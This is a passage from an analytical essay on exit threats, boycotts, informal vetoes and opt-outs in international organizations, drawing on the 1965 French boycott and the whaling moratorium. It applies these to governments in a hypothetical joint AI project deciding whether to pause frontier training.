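The fullest record of such departures is in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026), which counts 488 exits between 1914 and 2022 across 198 countries and 534 organizations. Of these, 387 were voluntary withdrawals and 101 were suspensions, in which the organization forced a member out. That is three or four withdrawals a year worldwide, and the rate has not risen. About half of the countries that withdrew later returned. The United States has twice left and rejoined UNESCO, the UN's cultural organization, and is due to leave a third time at the end of December 2026.

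The two researchers see withdrawal mainly as a bargaining tactic. In an article for the politics site Good Authority, they estimate that a wish to negotiate change motivated two thirds of withdrawals. Governments are more likely to withdraw when their preferences have moved away from those of other members and when their power is declining, since a declining country expects a worse deal later. Nationalist or populist governments complain more but do not leave at a higher rate. A government that opposes a pause is by definition at odds with the other members on the question that matters most to the project. Whether it also counts as declining depends on whom it compares itself with. It has reason to act at once if it fears that rivals outside the project will overtake it during the pause, but it may prefer to wait if it is learning fast from its partners.

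The pair write that, by some calculations, governments fail to carry out about 90 percent of their threats to withdraw. One of their examples is Trump's 2018 threat to leave NATO, the Western military alliance, which he called obsolete and unfair in how it shared costs. The other members sped up their increases in military spending, and the United States stayed. The allies had already promised in 2014 to spend 2 percent of national income on defense, so the threat at most made them move faster toward a goal they had accepted.

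A smaller dataset covers threats directly. In *International Organizations in Turbulent Times*, Panke, Grundsfeld and Tverskoi studied 73 regional organizations between 1945 and 2022 and found more than 120 threats to withdraw and more than 50 exits. If a single threat had preceded each exit, governments would have carried out roughly four threats in ten, not one in ten. Some exits presumably came without any threat, so the true share is probably lower, but the gap between the two datasets is a reason not to rely on either figure. Their later book, *Exit Threats in Regional International Organizations* (2025), traces these threats partly to members' inability to get their way under majority voting, which is also the tenth government's position.

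### Why 90 percent is the wrong number for a pause

It would be a mistake, for several reasons, to conclude that the tenth government has a 10 percent chance of leaving. A 10 percent risk would make the pause an easy decision, because the break-even exit probability in the earlier example was 40 percent, or 29 percent if the other governments would resume training after a departure.

Most importantly, a threat can lapse because it succeeded. The postal threat counts among the 90 percent that were not carried out, since the United States did not leave, but it would be wrong to call it a bluff. A majority that plans to refuse a demand needs to know how often members leave when others refuse. Nobody knows the real numbers, but as an invented example, suppose that governments make 100 threats and carry out 10, and that the other members give in to 40. All 10 exits then come from the 60 refusals,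 a rate of 17 percent. If half of the 40 governments that got their way would otherwise have left, refusing every demand would have led to 30 exits out of 100. A recorded rate of 10 percent is therefore compatible with a 30 percent chance of exit when the majority refuses, and 30 percent is slightly above the stricter of the two limits.

A count of exit threats that relied on press reports would tend to include too many idle threats and too few successful ones. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found their exits mainly by searching news databases, and they filled gaps from archives, organizations' websites and inquiries to staff. News reports are a good source for exits, because a withdrawal has a date and somebody has to record it. Threats are much vaguer. A president's aside at a rally may make headlines, while an ambassador's private warning may never reach a newspaper, especially if the other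 members quietly give in.

A single dispute can also produce many threats, so the share carried out can be low even when the government eventually leaves. A government that leaves after its tenth threat has carried out only 10 percent of them. Japan repeatedly threatened to quit the International Whaling Commission before it did, and in such a count its threats would have looked harmless until the last one.

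Talking about leaving is also different from giving formal notice. The first Trump administration gave notice on a nuclear arms treaty with Russia, on UNESCO and on a protocol about diplomatic disputes, and it left all three. Only the postal notice led to a new deal. Its notice to the World Health Organization lapsed because voters had replaced the president who sent it, and the United States has since left that organization too. These are a few decisions by one unusual government, but they suggest that a majority should worry much more about a letter of withdrawal than about a speech threatening to leave.

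If nine in ten threats are not carried out and each of the 387 withdrawals followed a single threat, governments must have made nearly 4,000 threats since 1914. That is hard to reconcile with the two researchers' remark that countries do not threaten to withdraw very often. Either the 90 percent describes a narrower set of cases, or many countries left without a recorded public threat. If many left without one, a member's silence before a vote on a pause would not guarantee that it meant to stay.

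In a 2023 article, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas examined when exit threats bring reform, and their later brief describes the conditions for success as "quite nuanced." They warn that exit alone rarely brings about deep change, and that a country that threatens to leave too often will stop being believed. Both points fit the postal case, where the demand was narrow and the United States had not often threatened to leave the union. A government that threatened to leave over a pause would be making a narrow demand in that it would ask the majority only to leave things as they are. But the demand would also be very broad, because giving in would mean accepting a danger that the majority had just judged too high.

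### What leaving costs

In the previous section's model, a member puts up with a longer pause if leaving would damage it more. The damage to reputation is real but moderate. *The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2025) links withdrawal to worse political risk ratings and lower investor confidence. Withdrawal also makes a country less likely to win a temporary seat on the UN Security Council, and other countries less likely to sign treaties with it. For economic organizations, the paper also tests material losses and finds them limited on average. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas expected this, partly because governments choose which organizations to leave and can often find substitutes. The average therefore understates the losses that countries that considered leaving but stayed would have suffered by leaving.

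*Damaged Relations*, by Schmidt, measured how leaving a treaty affects later cooperation. Between 1945 and 2010, governments ratified multilateral treaties 74,255 times and withdrew unilaterally only 572 times. For the 222 cases in which a country was the first to leave a treaty, Schmidt compared how fellow members and outsiders behaved toward that country before and after it left. Fellow members ratified 7.9 percent fewer agreements with it over the next seven years, while outsiders showed no similar reaction. The effect was larger when the departure attracted more attention, and after exits from security and economic treaties it extended to agreements on other subjects.

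A government that left a joint AI project should expect a stronger reaction than average, because the agreement would be prominent and have both security and economic stakes. The countries most offended would be its former partners, who might also supply its chips. But if its leaders believed that going on alone would win them a decisive technology, the prospect of missing out on a few treaties would hardly stop them. The penalties that deter a government from quitting a trade body may be far too small here, and the majority would do better to consider which benefits of the project the government would lose by leaving.

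A member's exit could also threaten the project's survival. In *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) find that organizations usually survive a withdrawal and are sometimes better off, because the remaining members agree more with one another. Panke, Grundsfeld and Tverskoi (2025) find that regional organizations often respond to exits and exit threats by strengthening their institutions. But von Borzyskowski and Vabulas also find that the departure of founding members can hasten an organization's end, and nearly every member of a young AI project would be a founder.

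One country's exit does not usually lead to others, but a powerful country's exit can. After the United Kingdom left the UN's industrial development agency in 2012, eight more followed within five years. A second departure from the joint AI project is therefore more likely if the tenth government is one of its larger members.

### Whether a public threat ties a leader's hands

The minister of the tenth government might try to make the threat more believable by issuing it in public. James Fearon explained the logic in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994), which models a crisis between two states. At every moment, each leader can attack, back down or let the crisis continue. The longer it continues in public, the higher the audience cost of backing down. At some point backing down becomes worse than fighting, and the leader is locked in. A leader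 who did not mean to fight would hesitate to risk these audience costs, so the other side can learn something when a leader does risk them. Fearon concluded that governments that answer to strong domestic audiences, especially democracies, can send more convincing signals.

By the same reasoning, whether a threat to leave is a bluff depends on the size of the audience cost. In the first section's example, the tenth government valued membership under the pause at 60 and going alone at 50, so its threat was a bluff. If its minister makes the threat on television and would lose 15 by retreating, staying is now worth only 45, and the government will leave if the others refuse, even though it originally preferred to stay. With an audience cost of 5, staying is still worth 55, so the threat remains a bluff.

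In *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007), Michael Tomz tried to measure how much public disapproval a leader faces for not carrying out a threat. He gave American adults a short story about a country that invades its neighbor. In one version, the president says the United States will stay out, and it does. In the other, the president threatens to send troops but does nothing. The invader wins in both, so any difference in opinion must come from the threat. Disapproval of the president was 33 percent in the first version and 49 percent in the second. That 16-point difference is large for a few sentences in a survey, although respondents had nothing else to judge the imaginary president by.

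Broken promises may not explain all of the gap. In *Decomposing Audience Costs* (2016), Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger pointed out that some people disapprove of a president for making the threat at all. Such voters would not push a leader to carry out the threat.

Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard made a broader attack in *The Cost of Empty Threats: A Penny, Not a Pound* (2011). They looked for audience costs in historical crises and found few clear cases. Leaders usually avoid threats that leave no way out, because they value their freedom of action. Voters care more about whether a policy is good than whether it matches the leader's earlier statements. Foreign governments, especially authoritarian ones, may not understand or believe that a leader faces such costs.

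The White House statement of October 2018 fits their description well. In it, the administration threatened to withdraw and, in the same paragraph, named its condition for staying, which was successful negotiations. That condition was loose enough for the administration to decide for itself when it had been met. After losing the vote on its preferred option, the American delegation accepted a compromise called "Option V." Navarro's side took the V to stand for victory, and he told reporters that the result was a total victory. Hussein also called it a victory, for the union and its members, and neither man had to explain a retreat at home. The nine governments could help the tenth in the same way by letting its minister announce some change to the pause, such as an earlier review date, as a concession won by the threat.

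All this evidence should be applied to exit threats with care, because the research deals with war. Tomz (2009), for instance, begins *The Foundations of Domestic Audience Costs* by asking what makes military threats credible. A threat to leave an organization has a different audience. Voters who dislike the organization may be glad to see the threat carried out. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, who have studied American support for withdrawal in a survey experiment, write that talk of leaving appeals to certain groups of voters when politicians tie it to the national interest. A minister whose supporters want to leave would suffer serious political damage by staying. If most voters want the pause, however, Snyder and Borghard's argument implies that they will forgive a minister who drops the threat, and may even be relieved.

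### Backing down on new evidence

A leader who wants to back down from a threat can say that the facts have changed. Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz tested this excuse in *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision* (2012), with survey experiments that used the same kind of story as Tomz's. Presidents who explained that new information had persuaded them not to act on a threat lost much less support than those who simply failed to act, apparently because the public punishes inconsistency less when it looks like good judgment.

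A pause in AI development is a good source of such excuses, because its purpose is to let researchers find things out. If they discover two months into the pause that the models' attacks came from a flaw that larger models would share, the tenth government's minister can announce that the country's own scientists have examined the result and that the country will stay. The excuse would be more convincing if those scientists had taken part in the research, and if the finding came after the threat, since a minister can't easily cite as news a result that everyone knew about when the threat was made.

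But a threat is weaker when the leader who made it can easily back down. If the nine governments expect new evidence every few weeks, they have reason to doubt that a public statement has committed anyone to leaving. On the other hand, if the researchers found that the flaw was confined to one model, the minister would have a respectable reason to demand an early end to the pause, and a stronger case at home for leaving if the others refused.

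The notice period also affects this. If it were twelve months, like the postal union's, the tenth government could give notice on the day of the vote, wait out the six-month pause, see what the researchers had found and then cancel the notice. It would have pressured its partners throughout without having to decide whether to leave.

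## France's boycott of the European Communities in 1965 and the veto it won

In 1965 France stopped sending ministers to meetings of the European Communities, the forerunners of the European Union. It remained a member and did not give formal notice that it would leave, unlike the United States, which had changed the postal union's rules by giving such notice. When the French ministers returned seven months later, France had gained an informal veto over decisions that the treaty allowed a majority to take.

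### Farm money and majority voting

In the Treaty of Rome, six countries (France, West Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg) agreed to build a common market in three stages of four years each. Their governments met in the Council of Ministers. From January 1, 1966, when the third stage began, a majority in the Council would be able to decide vital matters such as grain prices, trade agreements and movements of capital. As van Middelaar explains in *Spanning the River* (2008), this stage was to begin automatically, so President Charles de Gaulle could not prevent the change by voting against it.

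The boycott followed a dispute about farm subsidies. The temporary arrangement for financing them expired on July 1, 1965, and France wanted a new one for five years. The European Commission, the Communities' executive, instead proposed a package in which farmers would gradually come to receive all their payments from a European fund, import duties would go directly to the Communities, and the European Parliament would gain real power over spending. If the Commission supported a change that the Parliament had made to the budget, five of the six governments would have to vote together to block it, so two small countries could have carried the change against the other four. De Gaulle opposed both the new budget powers and majority voting, according to CVCE's *The Luxembourg Compromise (January 1966)* (2013).

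France asked the Council to settle farm funding separately. Italy, West Germany and the Netherlands refused, partly because their own parliaments wanted the European Parliament to have more influence and partly because they saw no reason to give France what it wanted without getting something in return. The talks collapsed in the early hours of July 1, and on July 6 de Gaulle recalled the French representatives. His foreign minister, Maurice Couve de Murville, revealed many years later that he and de Gaulle had discussed how to benefit from a clash a month before the meeting. De Gaulle privately called the farm dispute an unexpected pretext. Van Middelaar concludes that the real aim was to block majority voting.

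The disputes over farm money and voting had opposite defaults. If the governments could not agree on farm money, the old arrangement lapsed. France had a legal veto over a new farm deal, but it wanted the deal, so it needed its partners' consent and they could demand something in return. Majority voting, which France opposed, would take effect even without an agreement, and France had no legal veto over it.

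### Seven months with an empty chair

The other governments, soon known as the Five, did not know how to respond at first. Belgium wanted to mediate, but West Germany and the Netherlands dissuaded it. On July 13 the Five met as the Council and declared the meeting legally valid. Their ministers kept meeting every month and their ambassadors every week. They made no major decisions, and France approved the others in writing, but de Gaulle had expected the Council to stop working without him. The meetings also made it harder for him to bargain with the five governments one at a time.

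In October Couve demanded a comprehensive revision of the treaty. The Five replied in public that any solution had to be found within the existing treaty, and invited France to a special Council meeting without the Commission, whose ambitions had annoyed the French. They also signed a secret declaration that the treaty must not be changed, and showed it to the French government.

By then farmers, who made up about a fifth of the electorate, feared for their subsidies, and their largest federation called on its members to vote against de Gaulle in the presidential election. He had expected to win outright in the first round on December 5, but got only 44 percent. Before the second round, which he won, he signaled that France would accept the invitation. Many of his voters had more to lose from the boycott than his partners did, so he suffered politically for carrying out a threat, whereas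 research on audience costs concerns leaders who suffer for dropping one.

The Five could wait for the French election because postponing large decisions for half a year did them little harm. Nine governments that wanted to pause AI training could not wait as calmly for a tenth to resume talks if training continued in the meantime.

### What the governments agreed in Luxembourg

The six foreign ministers met in Luxembourg twice in January 1966. France wanted a guarantee that no country would be outvoted on a matter of vital national importance, and the Five refused to sign anything that violated the treaty. Paul-Henri Spaak of Belgium suggested limiting negotiations on such matters to three rounds, but Couve rejected this. The text they finally issued has four points, which the British government later published in Hansard (1974), the record of Parliament:

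1. When a majority could decide but very important interests of a member are at stake, the ministers will try "within a reasonable time" to find a solution that all can adopt.
2. France considers that in such cases the discussion must go on until everyone agrees.
3. The six governments note that they disagree about what should happen if no agreement is reached.
4. This disagreement does not prevent them from resuming their normal work.

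They also planned to adopt the new rules on farm finance by common consent, so France stood to get its money as well.

The Luxembourg compromise, as the text became known, does not grant anyone a veto. It also leaves open which interests are very important, who judges this and how long a reasonable time is. A British minister told Parliament in 1974 that it was a practical understanding and did not formally modify any treaty article. According to Eurofound's *Luxembourg compromise*, neither the Commission nor the European Court of Justice ever recognized it.

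France gained a veto because the other five members had only weak alternatives. Robert Marjolin, a French member of the Commission, thought the Five could have insisted on their legal position by outvoting France and, when it ignored the decision, taking it to court. He considered this conceivable but absurd, because it would have destroyed the Community. The first time France appealed to a vital interest against a majority, the others gave way. The Five had agreed among themselves not to make such appeals, but they soon did so too.

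Van Middelaar argues that the compromise made another walkout unlikely, since a country that can block a decision doesn't need to threaten to leave. The nine governments in the AI scenario could also stop exit threats by granting a veto, but then they could not pause the project if the tenth objected.

### How ministers avoided votes and then returned to them

Governments invoked the compromise perhaps ten times in fifteen years, but it affected far more decisions. The Council decided almost everything unanimously, even when nothing important was at stake, and a single objection could stop a discussion. Hundreds of Commission proposals never passed. The Belgian diplomat Jean De Ruyt counted between six and ten votes from 1966 to 1974, about 35 from 1975 to 1979, and about 90 from 1980 to 1984.

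On May 18, 1982, the Council overrode Britain's attempt to veto the annual farm prices. Britain had earlier accepted the prices but tried to block them because it was unhappy about the Community budget. The Belgian minister in the chair called a vote anyway, and for the first time the Council voted against the express wishes of a member that claimed a vital interest. Only Denmark and Greece supported Britain's right to block the decision. France sided with the majority, and its agriculture minister said that the Luxembourg Compromise had never been meant to let one country paralyze the Community. A month later a British minister conceded that the compromise was "not a legal document" (Hansard, 1982).

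Since 1966, Margaret Thatcher's habit of blocking decisions had irritated her partners, the Community had grown to ten members, with two more waiting to join, and France had elected a new president, François Mitterrand, who did not depend on de Gaulle's followers. In 1984 Mitterrand told the European Parliament that it was time to vote more often. The Single European Act, which took effect in 1987, wrote majority voting into five articles of the treaty, mainly to create a single market by 1992. That July the ministers also changed the Council's procedures. Until then, the country chairing the Council had decided whether to call a vote, but now it had to call one if a majority of ministers asked.

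The Council still reached most decisions by consensus, but a minister who held out too long could now expect to lose a vote, and so had a reason to settle. Germany's veto of farm prices in 1985 was probably the last successful use of the compromise. Britain considered invoking it against two social-policy laws in 1992 and 1993, but feared this would backfire.

### Whether the compromise caused the paralysis

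Golub's *In the Shadow of the Vote?*, a statistical study of decisions between 1974 and 1995, finds that European decision-making in the 1970s was "anything but paralyzed" and that scholars have greatly overstated the effect of the Luxembourg compromise. Most textbooks, by contrast, blame the compromise for paralyzing decision-making until the mid-1980s. The study's data begin eight years after the compromise, so they cannot show what it changed at the time.

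The Luxembourg Compromise may merely have recorded an existing habit. According to *Knowing the Limits*, a study of informal bargaining in the EU, consensus had been the norm in the Council from the start because governments agreed that outvoting one another was politically unwise. Of more than five hundred decisions in the Community's first eight years, the West German mission in Brussels counted only four to ten taken against a minority. That is close to De Ruyt's figure for the years after 1966.

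These counts are good evidence that majority voting was not common before the compromise, but they do not show that the compromise had no effect. The treaty had just opened important new subjects to majority decisions, so votes should have become more common after January 1966, and for almost a decade they did not. The Council does not seem to have been paralysed, since it adopted about four times as many legal acts in 1970 as in 1965, but ministers voted on an even smaller share of their business than before. The compromise probably prolonged the habit of deciding without a vote, which the treaty was supposed to end.

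A joint AI project could develop the same habit without a crisis. If its members settled everything by consensus for the first three years, the vote on a pause might be the first time they overruled a member.

### Why majorities give way to powerful members

A superpower can get other states to approve actions they would otherwise veto, according to Voeten's *Outside Options and the Logic of Security Council Action* (2001). Voeten uses a game-theoretic model of bargaining among states that can each block a decision, like the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. Normally, a veto leaves things as they are. But if a superpower can act alone or with an ally, a veto may lead to an intervention that the other states like even less than the proposal, so they do better to approve a milder version. The superpower gains, but usually doesn't get exactly what it wants.

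The evidence for this mechanism is suggestive. Voeten pointed to the large increase in cooperation through the Security Council after the Cold War, although the collapse of the Soviet Union could explain much of it. Good Authority's *All this has happened before … and it will happen again* (2013) gives Syria as another example. The United States had threatened to strike Syria without the Council's approval, then agreed with Russia on a plan to eliminate the country's chemical weapons and to put that plan before the Council.

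In Voeten's account, the superpower gets others to vote for something. Stone (2013), in *Informal governance in international organizations*, explains why powerful members can also escape rules that a majority is entitled to apply. A state has what Stone calls structural power if it has a good outside option and using it would hurt the others. Such a state cannot credibly promise to obey a rule that would badly damage its interests, because everyone knows it could do better by leaving. A weak state can make that promise because it has no better alternative. Strong and weak states therefore strike a bargain, usually a tacit one. The strong state gets its way when its interests are intense, and in ordinary times the weak ones get more formal votes than their resources would justify.

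In an invented example, a powerful member gains 10 a year from belonging to an organization. It loses 1 a year by obeying the rules for nine years, but would lose 30 by obeying a single decision in the tenth. It will obey for nine years and then refuse, whatever it signed. If the other members value its presence enough, they will give in. A decision to stop frontier training could be similarly rare and damaging to a strong member, so a long record of obeying majority votes would be weak evidence of how that member would respond to a pause.

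Stone's main evidence comes from the International Monetary Fund, which lends to countries in financial trouble. The United States holds 17 percent of the votes but "runs the show," according to PONARS Eurasia's *Controlling Institutions*, a report on a talk by Stone. American officials intervene before proposals reach the fund's executive board, and most states that disagree abstain instead of voting no. Stone's own *Controlling Institutions* draws on the fund's archives, interviews with its staff and directors, and its records of loan conditions. The theory predicts that the United States will seek exceptions only for countries that matter to it and urgently need money, and Stone found this pattern. American influence limited the conditions on loans to such countries, while the fund's staff had broad authority over ordinary loans. This is strong evidence that informal power comes and goes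 with a powerful state's interests. However, it concerns one dominant member that wanted easier terms for countries it favored, not a member resisting a halt.

The European case fits Stone's theory less neatly. France in 1965 was the most powerful of the six members and cared intensely about the outcome. But small countries later used the same veto, and Britain, a large one, failed when it tried to use it in 1982. Stone acknowledges that another researcher, Kleine, disputes the importance of power in the European Union and argues that governments make informal concessions to help one another through political trouble at home, since they may later need the same favor.

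So a member could hold an informal veto either because it could do damage by leaving, or because its partners believe it faces real domestic pressure and expect to need similar help themselves. The tenth government in the scenario, with its data center and a fifth of the scientists, could have the first kind of veto. A member with no chips and few experts could have only the second, which would probably be weaker in an AI project than in the European Community, where ministers traded favors on hundreds of laws.

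Any government can exaggerate its troubles at home. In 1965, a West German official asked who should decide whether a country's vital interests were at stake, and was not sure the problem had a solution. *Knowing the Limits* proposes leaving the judgment to a member that opposes the concession. If that member recommends giving way, the others can believe it, because its only gain is avoiding a damaging conflict. By this reasoning, the nine governments could ask a firm supporter of the pause to assess the tenth's claims. Advice to refuse would be much weaker evidence than advice to compromise, since the supporter wanted to refuse from the start.

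### How the default decides whom a veto helps

When France or another member blocked a European decision, existing policy usually stayed in force, so the informal veto favored the status quo. In an AI project, what stays in force after a veto depends on the charter.

Suppose the charter of the ten-government project lets training continue unless a majority votes to stop it. Nine governments want a six-month pause, but the tenth threatens to leave, so the others don't hold the vote and training continues. Now suppose the charter instead requires a majority to approve each training run larger than the last. The nine withhold approval, and training stops when the current run ends. The tenth can still threaten to leave, but the pause doesn't depend on a vote that it could block.

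The rule matters just as much if the tenth government is the cautious one and the other nine want to continue. Its informal veto can stop the next training run if each run needs approval, but blocking decisions does not help it if training continues by default.

| Who holds the informal veto | Training continues unless members vote to stop | Each larger run needs a vote |
|---|---|---|
| A member that wants to continue, against nine that want a pause | Training continues | Training pauses |
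| A member that wants a pause, against nine that want to continue | Training continues | Training pauses |

The result depends entirely on the default, whichever side has the majority. Governments that expect some members to hold informal vetoes should therefore think at least as hard about the default as about how to divide the votes. Under an approval rule, however, one anxious or opportunistic member could hold up safe work for years, as single governments held up Commission proposals in the 1970s.

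The default does not change what the tenth government could get by leaving. If going alone is worth 70 to it and membership under a pause is worth 60, it will want to leave under either rule, and can then bargain as Voeten describes. For example, it might be able to train a model alone, without inspectors, using ten times the computing power of the last one. The other nine would prefer no larger run, but would approve an inspected run up to four times the size of the last to keep the tenth from going ahead alone. The tenth would accept a run as small as three times the size rather than leave. The members are then likely to approve something between three and four times. An approval rule denies the tenth an easy veto, but the tenth can still get part of what it wants if it would do well enough outside the project.

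An approval rule also applies only when the charter requires approval. If researchers discover a danger halfway through an authorized run, stopping it takes a new decision, and a member that wants to continue regains its veto. The same problem arises if a pause expires automatically after six months, because the nine need a new vote to extend it and the tenth can threaten to leave again. If the pause instead lasts until a majority votes to resume, the tenth has to persuade the others that training is safe.

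Even a right to delay a decision works differently under the two rules. In 1994 Britain and Spain objected that admitting new members would make it harder for a minority to block EU decisions. The ministers agreed in Ioannina, Greece, to seek a broader agreement "within a reasonable time" whenever a minority was large enough to block a decision under the old threshold but not under the new, higher one. A British government statement in the John Major Archive named the Luxembourg compromise as one of Britain's remedies if the others broke this promise. A few extra weeks of talks about grain prices did little harm, but in an AI project where training continues by default, it would continue throughout any talks before a vote to pause.

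## The whaling moratorium and the countries that refused it

In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted for a moratorium on commercial whaling, against the wishes of member governments that wanted to continue and were free to leave. This is the closest precedent for pausing AI development over a member's objection, since France boycotted the European Communities to prevent majority votes that had not yet taken place. The moratorium is still in force. Norway remains a member but hunts whales commercially despite it, Iceland left and came back, and Japan left in 2019.

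### Three quarters of the votes and a right to opt out

Fifteen countries signed the Commission's founding treaty in 1946, hoping to conserve whales so that their whaling industries could continue. Under the Centre for International Law's *1946 International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling* (1946), each government has one vote and a simple majority settles most questions, but changing the catch limits requires a three-quarters majority of the members voting for or against.

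On July 23, 1982, 25 members voted to set all commercial catch limits to zero, 7 voted against and 5 abstained. An official gave the same count at a hearing of the US Congress (1982) soon afterwards. Excluding abstentions, 78 percent voted in favor, and two more votes against would have defeated the proposal.

Brazil, Iceland, Japan, Norway, Peru, South Korea and the Soviet Union voted against the moratorium. Only eight countries in the Commission still had whaling industries, according to EBSCO's *International Whaling Ban Goes into Effect*. In *The "Whale War" Between Japan and the United States* (1989), the Japanese law professor Kazuo Sumi, a critic of the moratorium, writes that from 1975 the United States encouraged countries without whalers to join so that a ban could get three quarters of the vote. Most countries that voted for the moratorium therefore gave up nothing, whereas nine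 governments that paused their own AI project would bear much of the loss themselves.

The International Whaling Commission's *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling* set catch limits to zero from the 1985–86 Antarctic season and the 1986 coastal season. The rule had no end date, but the Commission was to assess its effects on whale stocks by 1990 and consider setting other limits.

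The treaty also let members opt out of new rules. A government had 90 days to object, and if one did, the others got at least another 90 days to do the same. The rule then bound everyone except the objectors, who stayed exempt until they withdrew their objections. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected to the moratorium. In the ten-government scenario, a similar provision would let the tenth government object by letter, lawfully go on training, and keep its seat and its access to the shared models.

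At first the moratorium had little effect because countries could opt out. In its first Antarctic season, Japanese and Soviet ships killed 4,969 minke whales, according to the International Whaling Commission's *Total catches*. But the Soviet fleet made its last Antarctic hunt the next season. Peru had already dropped its objection in 1983 in return for keeping its quota for 1984 and most of it for 1985, according to a newspaper report in the New Zealand archive Papers Past. Brazil and South Korea also gave up commercial whaling, which left Japan, Norway and Iceland.

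### How the United States got Japan to drop its objection

The Commission cannot punish anyone, but the United States could. The US Supreme Court's *Japan Whaling Association et al v. American Cetacean Society et al* (1986) describes two American laws that made this possible. Under the Pelly Amendment of 1971, the Secretary of Commerce could certify that a country was undermining an international fishery program, and the president could then ban imports of its fish products. Secretaries certified countries five times over whaling. No president imposed the ban, but each time the threat secured a promise to comply. Congress grew impatient and passed the Packwood Amendment, which made part of the penalty automatic. A country certified over whaling would lose at least half of the fish it was allowed to catch in American waters.

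In November 1984 the two governments agreed that Japan would withdraw its objection to the moratorium and end commercial whaling by April 1988. Until then, the United States would tolerate limited catches, including up to 400 sperm whales in each of the next two coastal seasons. Conservation groups sued, arguing that the law required certification, and a district court agreed. Japan then said it would withdraw its objection only if the American government got that ruling reversed. An appeals court upheld the ruling, but the Supreme Court reversed it in June 1986. The Secretary had judged that a promise to stop in 1988 would do more for whales than sanctions and the risk that Japan would keep hunting, and the Court found this a reasonable use of his powers.

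The leverage did not last. Japan's last commercial whaling company closed in November 1987, and a month later a research ship left for the Antarctic under a treaty provision that lets any government permit its citizens to kill whales for science, in whatever numbers it chooses. The Secretary certified Japan in February 1988, and in April President Reagan ordered the cut in its fishing rights. But Japan's allocation in American waters was already zero that year, so the penalty was symbolic, as Sumi points out. Reagan also declined to ban Japanese fish imports.

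Japan took 273 minke whales in the first research season. By 2005 it was killing more than 1,200 whales a year in its research hunts. The International Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that Japan's Antarctic program did not comply with the treaty. Japan skipped one Antarctic season and resumed hunting there under new permits.

An AI pause would need a stricter rule about research than the whaling convention has. If safety research continues while frontier training stops, somebody has to decide which training runs count as research. If the charter left that decision to each government, any of them could train large models throughout the pause and call it research, and its partners might wait decades for a court to rule against it.

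### Norway stayed and Iceland left

Norway never withdrew its objection, but it stopped commercial whaling after the 1987 season and for several years took only small numbers of whales for research. Meanwhile, the Commission's Scientific Committee developed a new procedure for calculating safe catches, but the Commission refused to set quotas under it. Norway then announced that it would resume commercial hunting in 1993 with a quota of 296 minke whales, according to EBSCO's *Norway Resumes Whaling in Defiance of International Ban*.

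The other members could only protest. The International Whaling Commission's *Resolution 1998-1* (1998) called on Norway to stop whaling and cited three earlier resolutions making the same request. Norway's catch rose from 218 whales in 1995, the year of the first of those resolutions, to 625 in 1998.

Iceland had voted against the moratorium but had not filed a formal objection, so the ban applied to it. It hunted under research permits until 1989 and left the Commission in 1992, announcing that it meant to resume whaling. But the Commission's catch figures list no Icelandic whales between 1990 and 2002, and Iceland restarted its hunt only after rejoining.

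A likely reason is that it had nowhere to sell the meat. In 1979 the Commission had resolved that members should stop buying whale products from non-members and stop selling them whaling ships and equipment. An earlier resolution asked members to discourage their citizens from training crews, designing ships or providing finance for whaling by non-members. These resolutions were only recommendations, and members often failed to follow them at first. Sumi describes the *Sierra*, a pirate whaling ship that changed its registration from the Bahamas to Somalia to Cyprus while Japanese inspectors on board bought its meat. In July 1979, however, Japan made it illegal to import whale products from non-members, which closed an important market to any country that left. Members of a joint AI project could similarly agree in advance not to sell chips or rent computing power to a government that had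 left over a pause, but the agreement would work only if the main suppliers enforced it.

Iceland applied to return with a reservation that exempted it from the moratorium. Members argued about this for years, then accepted Iceland by 19 votes to 18 at a special meeting in 2002, as the International Whaling Commission's *2002 Special Meeting* (2002) records. Iceland began hunting whales for research in 2003 and commercially in 2006. By leaving and returning, it obtained the exemption it had not claimed in 1982. An AI project could prevent similar exemptions by requiring any government that rejoins to accept every pause then in force.

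Norway kept its opt-out and never left, while Iceland and Japan, which wanted to hunt commercially but had no opt-out, both left. Three countries are a tiny sample, but the pattern fits the idea that opt-outs and exit rights both protect members against being outvoted. It also means that American pressure in 1984 made Japan's later exit more likely. A government cannot renew an objection after the deadline, so once Japan had given up its objection, it could lawfully return to commercial whaling only by getting the rule changed or leaving.

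An opt-out could be worse for an AI project than an exit. A government that leaves the project loses access to the shared models and its partners' chips, but one that opts out may keep both and use them to get ahead while the others pause. Members could accept an opt-out from minor rules, but a pause that exempts the member most able to train frontier models achieves very little.

### What Japan's exit did to the catch

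In September 2018 Japan, which had threatened for years to leave the Commission, proposed a process for setting catch limits for whale stocks it considered abundant. The proposal needed 51 of the 68 votes cast but received 27, with 41 against and two abstentions. Masaaki Taniai, an agriculture minister, hinted that Japan would reassess its membership, according to The Canary's *A big win for whales as a bid to resume commercial whaling fails* (2018). In late December the government announced that it was leaving. Its spokesman, Yoshihide Suga, cited the lapsed 1990 deadline and argued that the Commission could not even "seek the coexistence of States with different views," the American broadcaster WJCT reported.

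Under the treaty, a member can leave on June 30 of any year with only six months' notice, given by January 1. Other members then have a month to give notice that they will leave on the same date. Japan resumed commercial whaling on July 1, 2019. No mass departure followed, and the Commission had 89 members in 2026.

The table shows how many whales the three countries killed, according to the International Whaling Commission. It counts each Antarctic season under the year the season began.

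| Year | Japan, all areas | Japan, Antarctic only | Norway | Iceland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 2,769 | 1,941 | 379 | 116 |
| 1990 | 327 | 327 | 5 | 0 |
| 2005 | 1,243 | 866 | 639 | 39 |
| 2018 | 640 | 334 | 454 | 152 |
| 2022 | 270 | 0 | 581 | 148 |

At the industry's peak, before the moratorium, commercial whalers killed an average of about 70,000 whales a year, according to Humane Society International, though quotas had fallen below 10,000 by 1984. Whalers and aboriginal hunters together killed 6,718 whales in 1986 and 1,213 in 2023, according to Statista's *Whaling no end in sight*.

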